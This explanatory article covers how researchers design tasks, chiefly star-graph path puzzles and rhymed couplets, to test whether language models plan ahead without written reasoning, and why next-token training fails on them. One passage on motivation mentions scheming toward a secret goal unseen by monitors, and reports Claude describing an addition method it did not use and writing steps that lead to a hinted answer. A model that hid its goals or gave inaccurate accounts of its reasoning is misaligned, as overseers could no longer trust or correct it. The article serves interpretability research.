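# Designing tasks that test whether language models plan ahead internally

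## What it means for a task to require lookahead

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, fixing each token before it produces the next. This order is poorly suited to texts in which an early word depends on a later one. For example, the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the word that follows, and the first turn on a route depends on the destination. Getting the early part right, other than by luck, requires lookahead, which means computing something about a later part of the output before producing an earlier part that depends on it.

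Researchers have built tasks to test whether language models look ahead without writing anything down. The tasks range from artificial graph puzzles to rhymed verse and computer code. They are hard to design because a model can often reach the right answer without lookahead, and the finished text does not show how the model got there.

### How a model generates text

Most of the models in these experiments are transformers, a type of neural network. Each run of the network, called a forward pass, yields one next-token prediction. The network takes in the text so far and computes, layer by layer, a long list of numbers, called activations, at every token position. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), MLP layers process information within a position, and attention layers move information from earlier positions to later ones. From the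 activations at the last position, the network computes a probability for each token in its vocabulary. The software running the network then picks one token, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again.

Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) point out in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* that every token gets the same amount of processing, whether it is easy or hard. But attention gives later positions access to the activations at earlier ones, so a result the network computed at the end of a question can still influence a word well into the answer.

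Writing one token at a time does not rule out lookahead. By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole response r₁, r₂, …, rₙ to a prompt p splits exactly into next-token probabilities:

P(r₁, …, rₙ | p) = P(r₁ | p) × P(r₂ | p, r₁) × … × P(rₙ | p, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents the chain rule of probability as the most tempting defence of next-token predictors. The rule writes the probability of a text as a product of factors, one for each token given the tokens before it. A predictor that got every factor right would therefore reproduce any distribution of texts, including texts by people who plan carefully. Even the first factor depends on what could come later, because the probability that a sentence continues with "an" is the summed probability of all continuations that begin with "an". But the chain rule doesn't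 show how a network with a fixed amount of computation per token could compute that sum, or whether training would ever produce a network that does.

### Training with the correct answer in view

During training, the model learns to predict each token of an existing text from the tokens before it. For a prompt p with correct response r, training adjusts the network to raise the sum of log P(rᵢ | p, r₁, …, rᵢ₋₁) over all positions i. In this method, called teacher forcing, the model is given the correct earlier tokens even where it would have written different ones. During generation, the model continues from its own output, including any mistakes.

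Under teacher forcing, a model is trained to predict each token from the correct preceding text, even when its own earlier predictions were wrong. If the training sentence is "Someone who handles financial records is an accountant" and the model predicts "a" after "is", it is penalised for that one prediction but then given "an", which makes "accountant" easy to predict. When generating text, the model would have to continue from its own "a". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, suggest that teacher forcing may therefore reduce the pressure on a model to plan.

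Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish two criticisms of next-token prediction that critics often conflate. The first is that errors accumulate during generation. At a 1% chance of error per token, a 200-token answer has a more than 86% chance of containing at least one error. This is a problem with execution, because the model may still predict the right next token nearly every time, and a program that checks its output and backtracks could correct the answer. The second criticism, which is their own, is about learning. On tasks that need lookahead, teacher forcing may never produce an accurate predictor, because the model can learn to read each answer token off the correct previous one. They call this the Clever Hans cheat.

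Teacher forcing still leaves some incentive to prepare. Later positions read from earlier ones, so training on an error at a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. This can lead to what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, in which the network computes something at one position that is of no use there but helps at later ones. They tested for it on a synthetic task in which each position's input had to go through a calculation that only later positions needed. Ordinary training brought the normalised error to 0.096 or less in every setting. When they blocked the training signal from later positions to earlier ones, the error stayed between 0.97 and 1.26, the upper figure being the score of a model that always outputs zero. So transformers can learn to prepare when a task requires it. On ordinary text, the same comparison found little pre-caching in models of GPT-2's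 size and more in one with 2.8 billion parameters, which is still much smaller than today's leading models.

### One couplet, two procedures

Fluent text is poor evidence of planning. Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model, to complete a rhyming couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model answered "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have arrived at that line in at least two ways.

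An improviser and a planner can both write "His hunger was like a starving rabbit", but they choose the words differently. The improviser chooses each word only when it is due. The first line is about wanting food, so "His hunger was" is a natural start and "like a starving" is a natural continuation. The rhyme affects only the improviser's choice of the last word. It has to be a noun for something that can starve, has to do with carrots and rhymes with "grab it", and "rabbit" happens to fit. The planner settles on "rabbit" before writing "His", and uses the comparison "like a starving" because a comparison is a good way to bring a rabbit into a line about a man.

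Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the researchers expected Haiku to improvise the rhyme in a couplet but found that it planned ahead. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) found that the much smaller Gemma-2-2B improvises the rhyme in the same couplet.

Most writing can be improvised because almost any half-finished sentence has some acceptable continuation. Bachmann and Nagarajan give the example of a novel that opens with a conflict, then tells a backstory, then uses the backstory to resolve the conflict. The novelist has to settle the backstory before writing the opening. They conjecture that a model without lookahead would invent conflicts and backstories arbitrarily and then force a contrived resolution. The plot would be bad, but every sentence could still read well. They concede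 that the conjecture is hard to test.

### Forward planning, backward planning and written plans

*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) divides planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents, at an early position, some property of a later "goal" token, such as its rhyme. In backward planning, the model uses that representation to generate the tokens in between. The paper calls planning successful if the representation causally affects the goal token and the words in between make that token more likely.

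Hanna and Ameisen define planning causally: a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a word or concept that meets two conditions. First, the representation must cause the model to produce that word at a later position, beyond the next token (forward planning). Second, it must cause the model to write a context that "licenses" the word, meaning one in which the word fits (backward planning). In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and deleting that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning alone, because "is" would follow "Texas" whatever the capital was called. In the sentence about the accountant, a representation of "accountant" that makes the model write "an" meets both conditions.

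The stricter usage is better for judging tasks, because lookahead matters only where an earlier word depends on a later one. A representation that sits in the activations until its word is due has not helped with any earlier word. Below, forward planning means that an internal representation of a later word causes the model to produce that word. Backward planning means that the representation also shapes the words before the later one. Improvisation means that the model chooses each word only when it is due.

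A model can also plan in text instead of inside the network. If it lists rhymes for "grab it" before composing the line, the goal word is already in its input when it starts the line, so it needs no hidden lookahead. Maar and colleagues call plans in text explicit and plans in the activations implicit. Written reasoning, the intermediate steps that a model outputs before its answer, can therefore remove the need for lookahead that a task is meant to create, so experimenters have to prevent it. Hanna and Ameisen, for instance, put a command in their couplet prompts that stops the model from reasoning in text before it answers.

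The distinction also explains much of the interest in the subject. Developers can read written reasoning to check what a model is doing, but they can't read a plan that exists only in activations this way. Hanna and Ameisen name the risk of scheming, in which a model works towards a secret goal without alerting its monitors. Written reasoning can also misdescribe what happened inside the model. Anthropic reports that Claude, when asked how it had added 36 and 59, described carrying the one, the standard school method, but its activations showed one pathway estimating the approximate sum and another working out the last digit. When given a hint about the answer to a hard problem, Claude sometimes worked backwards from the hint and wrote out steps that led to it. Some hidden plans are harmless, such as planning a rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen found little complex planning in the models they examined,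 which had at most 14 billion parameters, but the ability grew with size.

### Looking inside the network

The text a model writes does not show how the model produced it, so researchers study the activations. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sorts this evidence by what the researcher did. Observing activations supports claims about correlation, while changing them supports claims about how that change affects the model's output on the prompts tested.

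A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a piece of information out of a network's activations, such as the rhyme that will close the next line. If the probe does well on new texts, the information is present, but the network may not use it. Hanna and Ameisen note that a probe could predict many future tokens of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, even though that sequence takes no planning. Future words can also be readable by accident, when information that helps with the present token happens to help with later ones. Wu and colleagues call these traces breadcrumbs. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) supports that account with its finding that, in Gemma 2, pre-cached information contributed less to predicting tokens up to five places ahead than information that served the next token directly. *Open Problems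 in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) recommends using probes only to generate hypotheses for causal tests.

In steering, one such test, the experimenter adds a chosen vector to the model's activations and observes how the output changes. Maar and colleagues take the average difference between activations on lines with one rhyme and lines with another, multiply it by 1.5 and add it at a single position near the end of a couplet's first line. In one case, a second line that had ended "where true joy will sing" instead ended "bathed in a golden light". This shows that an edit at an early position can change both the ending and the words before it, but it does not quite show that the model had a plan there. The vector may have changed the model's record of how the first line ended, which a model without a plan would also use when it reached the rhyme. Steering too strongly can also produce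 nonsense, which Nainani and colleagues do not count as planning. A failed attempt doesn't prove much either, because, as Joshi and colleagues observe, directions that a probe reads accurately sometimes fail to steer.

Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those the network computed in another. *PatchLens* (2026) explains it with two prompts, "The Eiffel Tower is in", which leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in", which leads to "Rome". The experimenter runs both, then runs the Colosseum prompt again with the activation at one layer and position copied from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation was enough to carry the difference. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), copying from a working run into a corrupted one tests whether the activations are enough to restore a behaviour, while copying from the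 corrupted run into the working one tests whether the behaviour needs them. Neither result implies the other, and even a clear effect does not establish that the patched site is the only mechanism. Patching can also help show whether a model uses the information that a probe finds. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui could read the coming rhyme from models of three families, but patching found only one model, Gemma-3-27B, that relied on it.

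Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for. Sparse features relax that requirement. Single neurons tend to respond to many unrelated things, so researchers train a second network to re-express the activations through a much larger set of features, few of which are active on any given input. They label each feature by the texts that activate it most and the words it makes more likely. If a "rabbit" feature is active before the line begins, that suggests a plan, which the researcher can test by suppressing the feature. The label remains a hypothesis, and the decomposition is imperfect. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested four leading methods on artificial data with known features,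 and three of the methods recovered only 7–9% of those features. On real models, random baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained features. Failing to find a "rabbit" feature is therefore weak evidence that a model did not plan.

### The designer's two questions

The designer of a lookahead task has to ask whether the task requires lookahead and, if a model succeeds, whether the model used it.

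Whether a task requires lookahead depends only on the task, so the designer can study this before running any model. The designer looks for shortcuts, which are rules that use only nearby or surface information and still give right answers. The carrot couplet doesn't require lookahead, since an improviser can complete it. Choosing between "a" and "an" has a cruder shortcut, because most English nouns take "a" and a model that always writes "a" will usually be right. Bachmann and Nagarajan designed a puzzle, the star graph, to rule out such shortcuts. Several equally long arms run out from a centre node, and the model must list the nodes from the centre to the end of one particular arm. Nothing at the centre distinguishes the right arm from the others, so choosing the first node after the centre requires lookahead. The later nodes don't require it, because each is just the next one along the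 arm.

Whether a task requires lookahead is a separate question from whether a particular model uses it on that task. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, planned a rhyme that it could have improvised. A model can also score well on a task meant to require lookahead by using a shortcut that the designer missed. A high score is stronger evidence of lookahead when fewer shortcuts remain, but if any do remain, the evidence has to come from interventions on the activations. Low scores also need careful interpretation. A model that writes "a accountant" may have failed to look ahead, but one that writes "a banker" may have planned a different word.

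## Specifying a task that shortcuts cannot solve

A designer can look for shortcuts on paper, by listing candidate rules and working out what each would score. The star graph is small enough for this. Let k be the number of arms and m the number of nodes on each arm, leaving out the centre. The example below has k = 3 and m = 3, with centre 7 and arms 7-4-9-2, 7-1-8-5 and 7-3-6-0. The model receives the nine edges in random order, each with the node nearer the centre first, and then the question:

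8 5, 7 3, 9 2, 7 1, 6 0, 4 9, 1 8, 7 4, 3 6. Start: 7. Target: 5.

The model has to name the first node after 7 on the way to 5, which is 1.

### An early choice that depends on a later node

The correct early token must depend on something that comes later. Here, 1 is correct only because its arm ends in the target, 5. If the target were 2, the answer would be 4, and if it were 0, the answer would be 3.

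If the model has to write the whole path through a star graph, only the first step requires lookahead. Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026), in *The Depth Ceiling*, therefore ask for only the first node. *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction* (2026) keeps the whole path but replaces the star's arms with a binary tree, so the path forks again after the first step and each choice requires lookahead. A model that guesses at d such forks gets the whole path right with probability 1/2ᵈ.

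Asking for the whole path causes a further problem with models that don't write from left to right. In *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion language models, which can fill in the positions of a text in any order. These models filled in the path backwards from the target, a direction in which a star graph has no forks. The paper concludes that the models had found an efficient shortcut instead of learning to look ahead. Asking only for the first node prevents this shortcut. Trainin and colleagues also built two control versions of the task, one that asks for the path in reverse and one that supplies the first step. Neither requires a choice at the centre, so a model that fails them has trouble reading edges, whether or not it can look ahead.

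### Options that look alike

A model that examines only the surroundings of each possible first step must not be able to tell which step is correct. In the example, 4, 1 and 3 each appear twice in the list, once beside 7 and once beside another node, so counting their appearances does not distinguish them. Bachmann and Nagarajan describe two procedures that solve the puzzle properly. A model can follow all the arms outwards and keep the one that ends in 5, or it can trace back from 5 to 8 to 1. The table compares the second procedure with some rules that require less computation.

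| Rule | Answer in the example | Accuracy over many instances |
|---|---|---|
| Name any of the ten nodes | a random digit | 10% |
| Name any neighbour of the centre | 4, 1 or 3 | 33% |
| Name the neighbour of the centre that comes first in the list | 3 | 33% |
| Name the neighbour of the centre with the lowest label | 1 | 33% |
| Name the second number of the fourth edge | 1 | 11% |
| Name the node next to the target | 8 | 0% |
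| Follow one arm at random and, if it misses the target, pick another | 1, two times in three | 67% |
| Trace back from the target | 1 | 100% |

Two of the worthless rules get this instance right by chance. Measuring their true accuracy requires many instances, each with new labels and a new edge order. For example, a rule that always picks the second number of the fourth edge would be right one time in nine, because the correct first step is the second number of exactly one of the nine edges, and a fair shuffle is equally likely to put that edge in any position.

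The rule that follows a single arm does part of the search the task requires. With k arms it scores 2/k, so it does worse as arms are added but is perfect when k = 2. As Xu and colleagues point out, if one of two arms misses the target, the other must reach it. Passing a test with two arms therefore shows at most that a model can follow one arm to its end.

Random labels matter as much as random order. If a generator numbered the nodes as it created them, starting with the target's arm, a model could always choose the right arm by picking the lowest label. The order of answer options can leak the answer in the same way. To remove such cues, *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) rebuilt ProsQA, a set of questions about which of two candidates can be reached from a given node. The new version assigns labels only after building the graph, shuffles the premises and lists the correct candidate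 first as often as second.

**Unequal arms.** Suppose the middle arm shrinks to 7-1-5 while the other two keep their length. A model can then check whether the node next to the target is also connected to the centre, name it if so, and otherwise guess a neighbour of the centre. If each arm end is the target equally often, this rule is right 1/3 + 2/3 × 1/3 = 56% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing alone.

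Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, took the same precaution in less regular graphs. They included two correct routes from start to goal, each through two intermediate nodes, and two decoy routes of the same length that end elsewhere. They then added side branches at random, at most two per node, to make each route's surroundings less revealing. Two of the four routes are correct, so a random guess among them succeeds half the time.

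**Edges that stay in order.** Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, tried an "arm-wise" shuffle, which changes the order of the arms but keeps the edges of each arm together:

7 3, 3 6, 6 0, 7 1, 1 8, 8 5, 7 4, 4 9, 9 2.

To solve this version, a model can find the 5, go back two edges and take the second number. The same count works for every arm and every instance (m − 1 edges for arms of other lengths), so a model using this rule scores 100% without following any edges. Frydenlund used the arm-wise order to simplify a task that the models had failed to learn. The paper also shows that a transformer needs only a fixed number of layers to make this jump, however long the arms are.

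Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, calls the jump a trivial solution and replaces the arm-wise order with a "causal-wise" one. Each arm's edges still appear from the centre outwards, but edges of other arms come between them:

7 1, 7 3, 1 8, 3 6, 7 4, 8 5, 4 9, 6 0, 9 2.

Going back two edges from the 5 now gives 6, which is wrong. The order still contains some information, because an arm that starts early also tends to end early. Two arms of three edges can interleave in 20 ways, and in 12 of them the arm that starts first also ends first. If all 20 are equally likely, a model can score 60% instead of 50% by naming the neighbour of the centre that is listed later when the target comes last in the list, and the one listed earlier otherwise. Shuffling all the edges removes this cue.

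### Depth that the designer can adjust

Xu and colleagues require harder versions of the task to need more planning steps. In a star graph, the designer can lengthen the arms without changing the graph around the centre. The shortest arms, with m = 2, don't qualify because the node next to the target would always be the answer. The middle arm, for example, would be 7-1-5. The rule that scored 0% in the table would then score 100%, and a transformer can follow this rule with a simple attention mechanism that finds an earlier occurrence of a token and copies its neighbour. Xu and colleagues therefore start at m = 3.

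Longer arms also mean longer lists, so a model might fail at greater depth because the graph is bigger. Comparing graphs of different shapes separates the effect of depth from the effect of size. A graph with k = 2 and m = 6 has only 13 nodes, while one with k = 10 and m = 3 has 31. If a model solves the larger graph but fails on the smaller one, size doesn't explain the failure.

The number of steps inside the network does not equal m either. Frydenlund (2024) gives several procedures a transformer could use. The simplest follow one edge at a time and need a number of layers proportional to the arm's length. Another joins stretches of path it has already worked out, doubling their length each time, so it needs only about log m layers.

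### Random graphs in which most targets are near

Star graphs are artificial, and a designer may prefer to generate graphs at random, but most random instances are easy. In *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search*, Saparov, Pawar and colleagues (2024) studied directed graphs without cycles. The model had to name the next node on a path from a start to a goal. Their simplest generator put the nodes in order, gave each one up to four parents among the nodes before it (most often one), and picked the start and the goal at random.

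They measured the difficulty of each instance by its lookahead:

L = min{|P|, maxᵢ |Sᵢ|}

P is the path from start to goal, the Sᵢ are the paths from the start that share no other node with P, and the bars denote the number of edges in a path. The formula takes a minimum because a model searching outwards from the start can determine the first step either by reaching the goal or by exhausting the other paths. In the three-arm graph every arm has three edges, so L = 3. If the other two arms were only 7-4 and 7-3, L would fall to 1. Node 1 would then be the only neighbour of the start with an edge leading further, so extending the arm to 5, even to a hundred nodes, would not make the choice harder.

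In 10 million 41-node graphs from the simple generator, L was usually 1 or 2. Larger values became exponentially rarer, and values above 6 practically never occurred. A model that can search only two steps could therefore get a high average score on a test made of such graphs. The remedy is to report accuracy separately for each L and generate enough graphs with larger values.

Saparov and colleagues' "balanced" generator starts from a chosen L. It lays a chain of L edges from the start to the goal, then attaches one or more other branches to the start, each L or L + 1 edges long. The resulting graph is nearly a star, and its regularity provides cues. No edge leads into the start, and exactly one leads into every other node, so a search backwards from the goal would never meet a fork. The generator therefore adds a chain that leads into the start. It then adds more nodes, each with up to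 three parents and three children, and tends to connect them to nodes that already have many edges. Finally, it shuffles the labels. The training data contain all values of L equally often. A small transformer trained on them did almost perfectly on test graphs from all the generators, including star graphs.

A weakness of L is that it counts steps outwards from the start. A star graph with m = 2 has L = 2, but a model that begins at the target needs only one lookup. A designer who relies on L should also check how far a backward search would have to go.

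### Answers that a program can check

A star graph has exactly one correct first step, which is known when the graph is generated. Random graphs can contain several paths to the goal. Saparov and colleagues chose one of them at random as the training answer, but in testing they accepted a node on any path to the goal. Otherwise, a model could be marked wrong for finding a different valid route.

Accuracy averaged over the tokens of a path is misleading. Suppose the model guesses the first step in the three-arm graph and then, under teacher forcing, looks up each of the other two nodes from the correct previous node. Its average accuracy is (1/3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 78%, although it has no lookahead. Trainin and colleagues avoid this by counting a path as correct only if every node matches.

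### More instances than a model can memorise

A model that has seen a question before may simply recall the answer. Frydenlund (2025) gives a formula for the number of ways to fill a star graph from a pool of n labels and choose a target:

k × n! / (n − km − 1)!

For the three-arm graph and the ten digits, this comes to 3 × 10!, or about 10.9 million. The formula counts each graph six times, once for every order of its arms, so there are about 1.8 million different questions. Frydenlund trained each model on 100 million samples, and a run of that length would present each of these questions about 55 times, though with the edges in different orders. With a pool of 100 labels, the number of different questions rises to about 3 × 10¹⁹.

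A huge pool of graphs also has a drawback. Training almost never repeats a graph with a different target, so the model can fit its training set through accidental associations between some node in the graph and the answer. Frydenlund (2024) countered this with "structured samples", which repeat a graph with another target. Repeating graphs is useful in testing too. If the designer gives the same list of edges with targets 2, 5 and 0, a fixed rule that ignores the target gives the same answer each time, so it gets at most one of the three right.

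The test questions must also be absent from the training data. Xu and colleagues generated their test questions first and discarded any training sample that matched one. Frydenlund (2025), Saparov and colleagues, and Trainin and colleagues generated new samples throughout training, so the model did not train repeatedly on a fixed set.

### No room for written reasoning

A model that can write "5, 8, 1" before answering traces the arm backwards in text, so it doesn't need to look ahead. Xu and colleagues trained large models to do this, and within about 20 training updates the models learned to solve graphs with arms of twenty nodes. This is a useful control because it shows that the models can read the graph and that the puzzle is easy.

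To exclude written reasoning, the designer can train the model on the answer alone or restrict the answer's format. *Reasoning about Reasoning* (2026) asks the model whether one node can be reached from another and has it reply in a form with a single true-or-false field. The version that allows reasoning adds a text field before it. Some models also reason in hidden text before they reply, which the designer has to turn off in the settings. Xu and colleagues, for example, set the reasoning effort of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 to "none".

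Telling a model not to write out its reasoning may not stop it from doing so. Qwen 2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, ignored this instruction, and Xu and colleagues left it out of the tests that relied on prompting. A designer who scored only the final number would have missed the problem, so the full outputs need checking.

### Scoring against chance

An accuracy of 50% is no better than guessing with two arms but far better with ten. Xu and colleagues therefore convert accuracy into a skill score:

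skill = (accuracy − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k)

A skill of 0 corresponds to guessing among the centre's neighbours, and 1 to perfect performance. With k = 3 and an accuracy of 0.50, skill is (0.50 − 0.333)/0.667 = 0.25. A model would get this score if it solved a quarter of the items and guessed the rest, since 0.25 + 0.75 × 1/3 = 0.50.

An intermediate score may also come from an incomplete search on every item. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) studied a small model that finds paths in trees by working backwards from the goal. When the path was too long for this method, the model could still make informed guesses from the parts it had traced.

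Skill can also be negative, down to −1/(k − 1). A model that always outputs the node next to the target scores −0.5 on the three-arm graph, which is worse than guessing, even though it has found the right arm. The wrong answers are therefore worth examining, because a model that outputs 8 has failed in a different way from one that outputs 3.

A model that guesses can show positive skill by luck on a small sample. Its accuracy on N items has a standard error of √[(1/k)(1 − 1/k)/N]. For k = 3 and N = 1,000 this is 0.0149, so an accuracy of 0.50 is about 11 standard errors above chance. Xu and colleagues calculate the exact probability that a guessing model would get at least the observed number of items right, and accept the result as better than chance only if this probability is at most 0.00001. The strict threshold is sensible because they test five values of k at each depth, and a success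 at any one of them counts.

A model with a weak but real ability can fail a test that has too few items. On 100 items, the number Xu and colleagues used for OpenAI's models, an accuracy of 0.50 with three arms is only about 3.5 standard errors above chance, so it would not pass. With ten arms, a model needs at least 26 correct answers out of 100 to pass, a skill of 0.178.

A model that passes the test was not just lucky, but it could still have used a shortcut. On the graph with one short arm, the rule that checks the node next to the target has an expected accuracy of 56%. Over 1,000 items, that is about 15 standard errors above chance, which is a stronger result than that of the model with a skill of 0.25.

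## Building the star-graph test and seeing next-token training fail on it

Bachmann and Nagarajan introduced the star graph in 2024 to test whether next-token prediction can teach a model to look ahead. Their models were small by today's standards, and later experiments have qualified their result, but most work on star graphs still starts from their procedure.

### The procedure

For each experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan fixed the number of arms k and the arm length m, and gave every training and test graph that shape. A program generates one sample in five steps:

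1. Draw km + 1 different labels at random from the numbers 0 to 99.
2. Make one label the centre and arrange the others into k arms of m nodes.
3. List every edge, with the node nearer the centre first, and shuffle the list.
4. Choose an arm at random, and append the centre as the start and the end of that arm as the goal.
5. Write out the correct answer, which is the whole path from start to goal.

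In the three-arm graph of the previous section, the answer for target 5 is 7, 1, 8, 5. Three punctuation marks separate the edges, the question and the answer, so a model trained from scratch needs a vocabulary of only 103 tokens. The training loss covers only the answer, because no model could predict a random graph.

Each experiment used 200,000 samples. Even the smallest shape, with two arms of four nodes, allows about 7 × 10¹⁷ different questions, so memorizing the training answers doesn't help a model on new graphs. The training and test graphs have the same shape, so an unfamiliar size or layout can't explain a failure.

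Bachmann and Nagarajan ran the experiment on three models. They trained GPT-Mini, a 12-layer transformer, and Mamba, a recurrent model, from scratch. The third, GPT-2 large, is a 36-layer transformer that OpenAI had already trained on ordinary text. Mamba carries a running summary of the text forward instead of using attention to look back at earlier positions, so if it failed too, attention would not be the cause.

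Training continued until the models fitted the training answers perfectly. GPT-2 large usually needed about ten passes through the data. The models trained from scratch got up to 500 passes, because networks sometimes start to generalise long after memorising their training set, an effect called grokking. In the test, the model generated the path from its own earlier output, and an answer counted as correct only if every node matched.

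| Graph | Nodes | Chance (1/k) | GPT-Mini | GPT-2 large | Mamba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 2, m = 4 | 9 | 50% | 49.8% | 48.9% | 48.5% |
| k = 2, m = 19 | 39 | 50% | 49.1% | 49.2% | 48.7% |
| k = 5, m = 4 | 21 | 20% | 19.1% | 19.4% | 20.2% |
| k = 10, m = 4 | 41 | 10% | 8.1% | 10.3% | 9.3% |
| k = 20, m = 4 | 81 | 5% | 0.0% | 3.5% | 0.0% |

On graphs with up to ten arms, every model scored about what it would get by picking an arm at random and following it to the end. The twenty-arm results are poor evidence about lookahead because the models struggled to fit even the training graphs.

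Other researchers have reproduced the failure. *The Belief State Transformer* (Hu, Ahn and colleagues, 2024) tested three of the same shapes on 10,000 new graphs each, and standard training never did better than 1/k. Frydenlund (2024) used ten times as many training graphs and reshuffled the edges on every pass, which makes memorising harder. On graphs with two to five arms of four nodes each, none of 44 training runs learned the task. The failure may depend on arms being at least that long, since Xu and colleagues later found that a small transformer could learn the first step when m = 3, but not when m = 4.

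### How training loses the backward route

During training, the model predicts each token with the correct earlier tokens already in its input. In the three-arm example, it has to predict the four tokens 7, 1, 8 and 5. The 7 is a copy of the start node. To predict the 8, the model only has to find the edge that begins with 1, since the correct 1 is in its input. To predict the 5, it finds the edge that begins with 8. The only hard token is the 1, because three edges begin with 7.

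The Clever Hans cheat is to look up each node from the correct previous one. It is named after a show horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, but was actually stopping when its coach gave an involuntary cue. When the coach was absent, the horse's answers were wrong. A star-graph model similarly loses its cues, the correct previous nodes, when it has to generate the path itself. It might begin with 3 and continue with 6 and 0, following real edges to the wrong target.

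A designer can find the previous section's shortcuts by studying the question, because they predict the answer from the question. The Clever Hans cheat instead uses one part of the answer to predict the next, which is possible only because the model sees the answer during training. More data can't remove this cheat, since the same lookup works on any number of graphs.

The lookup is harmless by itself, and a model that chose the right arm could use it to write the rest of the path. But according to Bachmann and Nagarajan, it keeps the model from using the later nodes to learn the backward route. If the model had to predict the 8 from the question alone, it would have to find the node before 5, which is the first step of that route. Once it had learned that step, it would need only one more lookup of the same kind to predict the 1. The model could learn one step of the route from each node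 on the path in this way.

Under teacher forcing, the model predicts the 8 without using the 5. Once it reliably predicts the later nodes this way, training has nothing left to correct on them. The model can then learn the backward route only from the first node after the centre, which is one answer token out of 20 when the arms have 19 nodes. A model that guesses evenly among k neighbours has a loss of log k on that token (0.69 for two arms) and almost none on the others.

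Bachmann and Nagarajan call this node the "Indecipherable Token". The models eventually predicted it on the training graphs, but their scores on new graphs show that they had memorised it.

### Why the first node is hard to learn alone

To find the first node in the example, a model has to make two lookups, from 5 to 8 and from 8 to 1. Learning only one of them does not help. Suppose the model gets from 5 to 8 correctly, but then takes the number two places before the 8 in "4 9, 1 8". It outputs 9. Or suppose it starts by taking the number two places after the 5 in "8 5, 7 3", which is 3, and then correctly looks up the node before 3. It outputs 7. Both outputs are wrong and no closer to the answer, so training does not reinforce the correct lookup.

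Bachmann and Nagarajan turn this into a lower bound on learning time. Let C be a set of candidate operations, such as "find this node in the list and output the number before it". If the task requires a chain of s operations, there are |C|ˢ possible chains. If any wrong operation in the chain makes the first node completely wrong, a learner that gets feedback only on that node has to search by trial and error, which takes time at least proportional to |C|ˢ.

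With ten candidate operations, an arm of four nodes requires three lookups, so there are 1,000 possible chains of operations. An arm of 19 nodes requires 18 lookups, so there are 10¹⁸. *Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) accordingly describes the star-graph result as a breakdown of next-token learning in the absence of exponential data or compute.

The bound holds only under certain assumptions, and the paper gives no formal proof of the overall argument. The main assumptions are these:

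- **No head start.** A model that has already seen similar paths worked out step by step may favour the right chain from the outset.
- **Independent steps.** The learner has to choose each operation separately. The star graph actually uses the same lookup every time, so a learner inclined to repeat one operation would have only |C| chains to try, or ten in the example, however long the arms are.
- **Long enough arms.** With few steps, the number of chains is small enough to search.
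- **Too many edge orders to memorise.** Otherwise, a model could remember where in the list the answer sits for each possible order of the edges, whatever the labels.

The smallest graph in the experiment seems to violate the last assumption. Its eight edges can be ordered in 40,320 ways, so 200,000 samples include each order about five times on average. The models still guessed, so having enough data to memorise the orders did not guarantee that they learned to use them.

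The bound is also more convincing for long arms than for short ones. At m = 4, the search covers only 1,000 chains, which seems manageable, yet the models failed as thoroughly as at m = 19. A network may have far more than ten operations to try, but nobody has counted them.

Hu and colleagues prove that once a model has perfected the Clever Hans cheat, learning the correct path is at least as hard as learning parity, the problem of deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. Flipping any one bit changes the answer, so a rule that ignores even a single bit does no better than guessing on random strings. Researchers conjecture that learning parity by gradient descent, the method that trains these networks, takes exponentially many samples and computations. This result is also about learning, since transformers can represent a solution to the star graph but training doesn't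 find it. The cause is still disputed, and Frydenlund (2025) showed that small changes to the task make it learnable with standard training.

### Checking the explanation

If the explanation is right, a trained model should follow any arm it starts on. Bachmann and Nagarajan tested this by inserting a random neighbour of the centre as the first node and letting the model continue. On graphs with up to ten arms, the two transformers followed that arm to its end at least 99.7% of the time, and Mamba at least 95.9%. With twenty arms, all three scored 0%. For GPT-2 large, this is hard to reconcile with its getting 3.5% of whole paths right on the same graphs.

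This test confirms that the models learned the lookup, but it can't show that they lack lookahead. A model that could plan its route might also follow the arm after a wrong first node, because the edges lead nowhere else. Accuracy on the first node is better evidence of whether the models plan. On graphs with k arms of four nodes each, it was about 1/k, or chance, for k = 2, 3, 5 and 10.

The Clever Hans cheat could cause this in two ways. The first node might be easy to learn by itself, but the cheat steers the network into a state from which training can't recover. Or the first node might be hard to learn by itself, and the cheat uses up the supervision that would have made it easier. To decide between these, Bachmann and Nagarajan trained GPT-2 large to output only the first node, which leaves no later nodes to cheat on. It scored 50.2% and 50.4% on the graphs with two arms, 18.9% with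 five and 10.4% with ten. Frydenlund's 2024 runs on the first node alone also failed.

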